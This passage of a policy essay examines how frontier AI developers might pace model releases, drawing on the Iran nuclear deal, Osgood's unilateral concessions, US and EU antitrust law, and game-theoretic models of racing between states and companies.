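Iran received no major sanctions relief until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had confirmed the first round of cuts. Inspectors then monitored the known sites continuously. If Iran objected to an inspection of a suspicious site, the dispute procedure required it to let inspectors in within 24 days. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, so the other parties would probably have had months to respond to a breach.

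AI developers are worse off in this respect. A breach at the start of METR's visit to Anthropic would not have appeared in METR's report for about 12 weeks, which is longer than the seven weeks or so that a leading model typically keeps its lead.

The agreement also allowed any of the other parties to restore UN sanctions by complaining to the Security Council. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could block them with a veto. This made the threat against Iran unusually credible, but the United States faced no comparable punishment.

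In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. One of his objections was that the limits would expire, so their end date became an argument for leaving years before it arrived.

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in small, announced steps about 60 days apart. It exceeded the stockpile limit, then the enrichment limit, and later dropped the restrictions on centrifuges. Iran said it would reverse these steps if sanctions relief returned. The European parties did not restore UN sanctions at that point. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed 3.67% and close to weapons grade.

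Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They had held off for years, and the deadline was part of the reason they acted.

Inspections under the Iran nuclear deal gave good warning, and the early exchange of cuts for sanctions relief worked, but there was no effective punishment when the United States, a powerful party, left openly. Trump could also leave without asking Congress because the deal was never a ratified treaty. The White House accord between AI companies is similarly fragile because any signatory can ignore it without anyone's permission.

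### Concessions without an agreement

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to begin making concessions without negotiating. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on the promised date whatever the rival does, and invites the rival to make one of its own. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but no more than necessary. Each side keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout.

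In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the test-ban treaty less than two months later. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later. The two sides did not agree on any inspections, so the United States could never fully check what Russia had done.

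Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators fits Osgood's method quite well. The company made it without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised the same. A developer could next delay a model's release by two weeks and see what its rivals do. As in Osgood's plan, it would keep the means to respond, because it could release the finished model at any time.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an autumn 2026 guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that admitting evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate, which is also an advantage for companies. The invitation to rivals is riskier. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using an earnings call to propose that its only rival stop competing on price. The FTC's case didn't depend on the rival accepting. A developer that tells competitors exactly what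 it will do if they delay their models could raise a similar concern.

### Why a release schedule may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually in that group.

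Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could easily count as an illegal restraint of trade, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A common release schedule has much the same problem. The companies would say they were acting for safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in 1978. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

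Felstead ranks three versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme by legal risk in a table that also includes information sharing and a pause required by law.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Help against defection |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone when to pause | Low | Little |
| Developers share technical safety findings and set their own dates | Low if narrow | Some, if the findings reveal breaches |
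| Each developer hires the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium | Considerable |
| Developers agree on pauses, checks and penalties | High | Strong |
| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low | Strong, if the government enforces it |

Written dates, breach notifications and penalties make a private agreement between developers more effective, but they also give anyone who wants to sue the developers strong evidence that the agreement exists. A vague public endorsement of "pacing" is much safer legally, largely because it doesn't commit developers to anything.

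Even so, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued within a week. They filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to any company slowing down by itself, but say that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable.

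The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and chief executives praising the same essay may not be enough. But even if the companies win, the lawsuit can take years and cost them a great deal. If they lose, they must pay the plaintiffs three times their losses. In an invented example, if ten million people each paid $240 a year and a court found that the slowdown had made the service 10% less valuable, damages would be $720 million for each year. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against even a well-meant schedule.

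European law raises the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". A formal contract isn't necessary. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a European Commission official confirmed in March that coordinating behavior or exchanging information can be enough. The official was discussing pricing software, but the rule isn't limited to prices.

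Article 101 exempts agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers, restrict the firms no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission approved a deal in which most European manufacturers of washing machines stopped making the least efficient models. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean car exhaust better than the law required.

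A minimum safety standard for releasing AI models would be more like the washing-machine deal. An agreement to slow the improvement of models, or to release them on common dates, would be closer to the car case. The comparison isn't exact, because the car makers were holding back a benefit to public health, while the developers would be trying to prevent harm. But it suggests that developers should agree on the standard a model has to meet to count as safe, and let each company decide when to build one that meets it.

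### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

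Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, then leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also saw no need for an exemption, because the law doesn't forbid legitimate cooperation on safety.

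Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. AI developers could use it as a model for warning one another about dangerous abilities or ways around safeguards. Six large companies already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found few public details about how they do it. Neither the 2014 statement nor the Forum's information sharing covers an agreement on release timing.

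Two existing laws offer partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies register certain joint projects, which courts then judge under the rule of reason, with actual rather than triple damages. It suits joint safety research much better than a release schedule. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsored for national defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow production would be awkward, but perhaps not impossible.

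The Justice Department and the FTC were also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, nearly all the antitrust experts who answered questions for the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI, but most wanted guidance. Several suggested that developers submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

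Such a letter would help with federal enforcement but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so only Congress can give developers complete protection. The subscribers, for example, could have filed their September lawsuit even if the Justice Department had approved of Amodei's entire essay.

### A government that can make the stages binding

If Congress required every frontier developer to delay releases, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even if it would restrict competition, so developers can jointly ask for a release schedule that they might not be allowed to adopt by private agreement.

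A government can also change the game that firms are playing by fining those that go early, whereas two rival states have nobody who could fine them. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of disaster, a developer gained 6 by going early if its rival waited and 9 if its rival went early too. An expected fine between 6 and 9 would turn that prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a larger one would make waiting best whatever the rival did. If the government caught half of all breaches, the fine itself would have to be above 12 for the first result and above 18 for the second.

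By late November no federal law set release dates for frontier models. According to Tam's *United States*, bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had passed. California already makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These state laws make breaches easier to see, but they don't set release dates either.

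Anthropic's draft bill would add outside evaluators who must report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave developers under fewer binding rules than before. A government with the power to require staged release can also use it unevenly, as it did in June when it restricted one company's models.

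### Investors and staff

A company answers to people who can sell its shares or leave for a competitor. Anthropic went public in November, and investors could now sue it for misleading them. That would explain why its prospectus separates its call for pacing from its own release plans.

Investors can have reason to support delaying a release. A disastrous release could destroy the company, and its share price reflects expected profits for years to come. They have less reason to support a delay when the risk falls mainly on the public, because shareholders lose money from the delay and gain little from preventing the harm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. This gives directors some protection if they choose to wait, but doesn't oblige them to.

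Employees can push a firm toward caution or away from it. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many held shares they would soon be able to sell. Six months later the head of OpenAI's long-term safety team, Jan Leike, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

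Staff who speak out can also shorten the detection lag. If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given month, there is an 87% chance that at least one will that month. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%, so a company that wanted to cheat would keep the group small. These figures assume that people decide independently. Whistleblower protection raises each person's chance of speaking up, and Tam notes that Connecticut has adopted it for frontier AI.

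Speaking out together carries a legal risk for the companies. The subscribers' lawyers cite the July petition as a sign that coordination had already begun. That seems to misread a public request to the government, but it may make companies more nervous about letting their staff sign another petition.

### Do models of states apply to companies?

RAND's model has two players, and both are countries. It assumes that each government chooses a pace and its companies follow. The countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most mental work. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. At the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

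(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the left side is 16, so if c is 40, two governments that understand the danger can wait together. But suppose a company would capture half of its country's extra gain from winning and bear a tenth of the harm. For the company, the left side would be 8 and the right side 4, so it would accelerate. The same technology can therefore put governments in an assurance game and their companies in a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's hopeful case applies to companies only if governments make them account for the harm they would cause to everyone else.

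Adding companies doesn't necessarily increase the temptation to accelerate. If there are five equal developers and accelerating gives one of them the same advantage over each rival as before, its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 37%. That gain is worth 13.5, compared with 16 when there are two developers. The problem is that each developer now has to trust four others instead of one. RAND leaves games with private firms and more than two players to future work.

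RAND also lets the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is only 10, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI, a country earns 10 if both hold back, 6 if both accelerate, and 15 if it accelerates alone. If a breach by either country leads both to accelerate from the next round on, they will hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 57%. A company that can hide its research for longer effectively plays longer rounds, so AGI is more likely to arrive before anyone responds.

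*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager, also models two states. The leader and the laggard can both do research, and any project might cause an accident that harms both. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The title refers to nuclear powers' practice of sharing civilian technology with countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

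This cooperation works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard suits both. In one example, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather stop sharing. If losing the race would hurt the laggard much less than in this example, the leader won't share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, but only within certain ranges of the other parameters.

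Paying the laggard to stop racing is less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and resumes racing before the payments end, so the deal can fail from the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Some sharing deals hold even when one side can't observe the other's research.

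Paying a competitor to stay out of the market is a classic antitrust violation, so companies can't count on courts to enforce a payment deal as they would an ordinary contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that drug companies could be liable for paying makers of generic drugs to delay their products. The sharing deal has a similar weakness, because the laggard promises not to compete for the most valuable product.

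OpenAI's charter makes an unusual one-sided promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would end the race between those two developers, but the charter leaves OpenAI to decide which projects qualify, and the promise would not restrain a third company. A lagging developer also has less reason to make concessions for official access to a leader's model if it can already copy the model by training on its answers.

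Stafford and Trager allow for research by private companies, but only where a state has privileged access to the results, for example through export controls, so their model fits a deal between the United States and China better than one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Developers in rival states

An agreement between an American and a Chinese developer would have the disadvantages of agreements between states and of agreements between firms. No court could reliably enforce it in both countries, and American antitrust law could still apply. Either government could also order its own company to break the agreement. Chinese companies work closely with their government, while the United States can restrict exports or take over technology it considers vital to security.

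American developers therefore have to consider how long they can wait before Chinese developers catch up. If each new model doubled the speed of research and Chinese developers kept their pace, waiting 90 days before using each model internally would use up a four-month lead by the third model, while a 12-month lead would last through the eighth. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out more slowly.

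In July 2025 the White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI, though China had its own goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither country's position would make a developer in the other confident that waiting was safe.

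The United States and China have agreed on limits before, though much narrower ones. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gave up little, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Delaying a commercially valuable model would be a larger sacrifice and much harder to verify.

According to RAND, the two countries could cooperate if both judged that the danger outweighed the prize and each could check what the other was doing. Until then, a US developer could promise to wait only while the United States kept a minimum lead. Someone would have to measure that lead, and published estimates already range from about four to 12 months.
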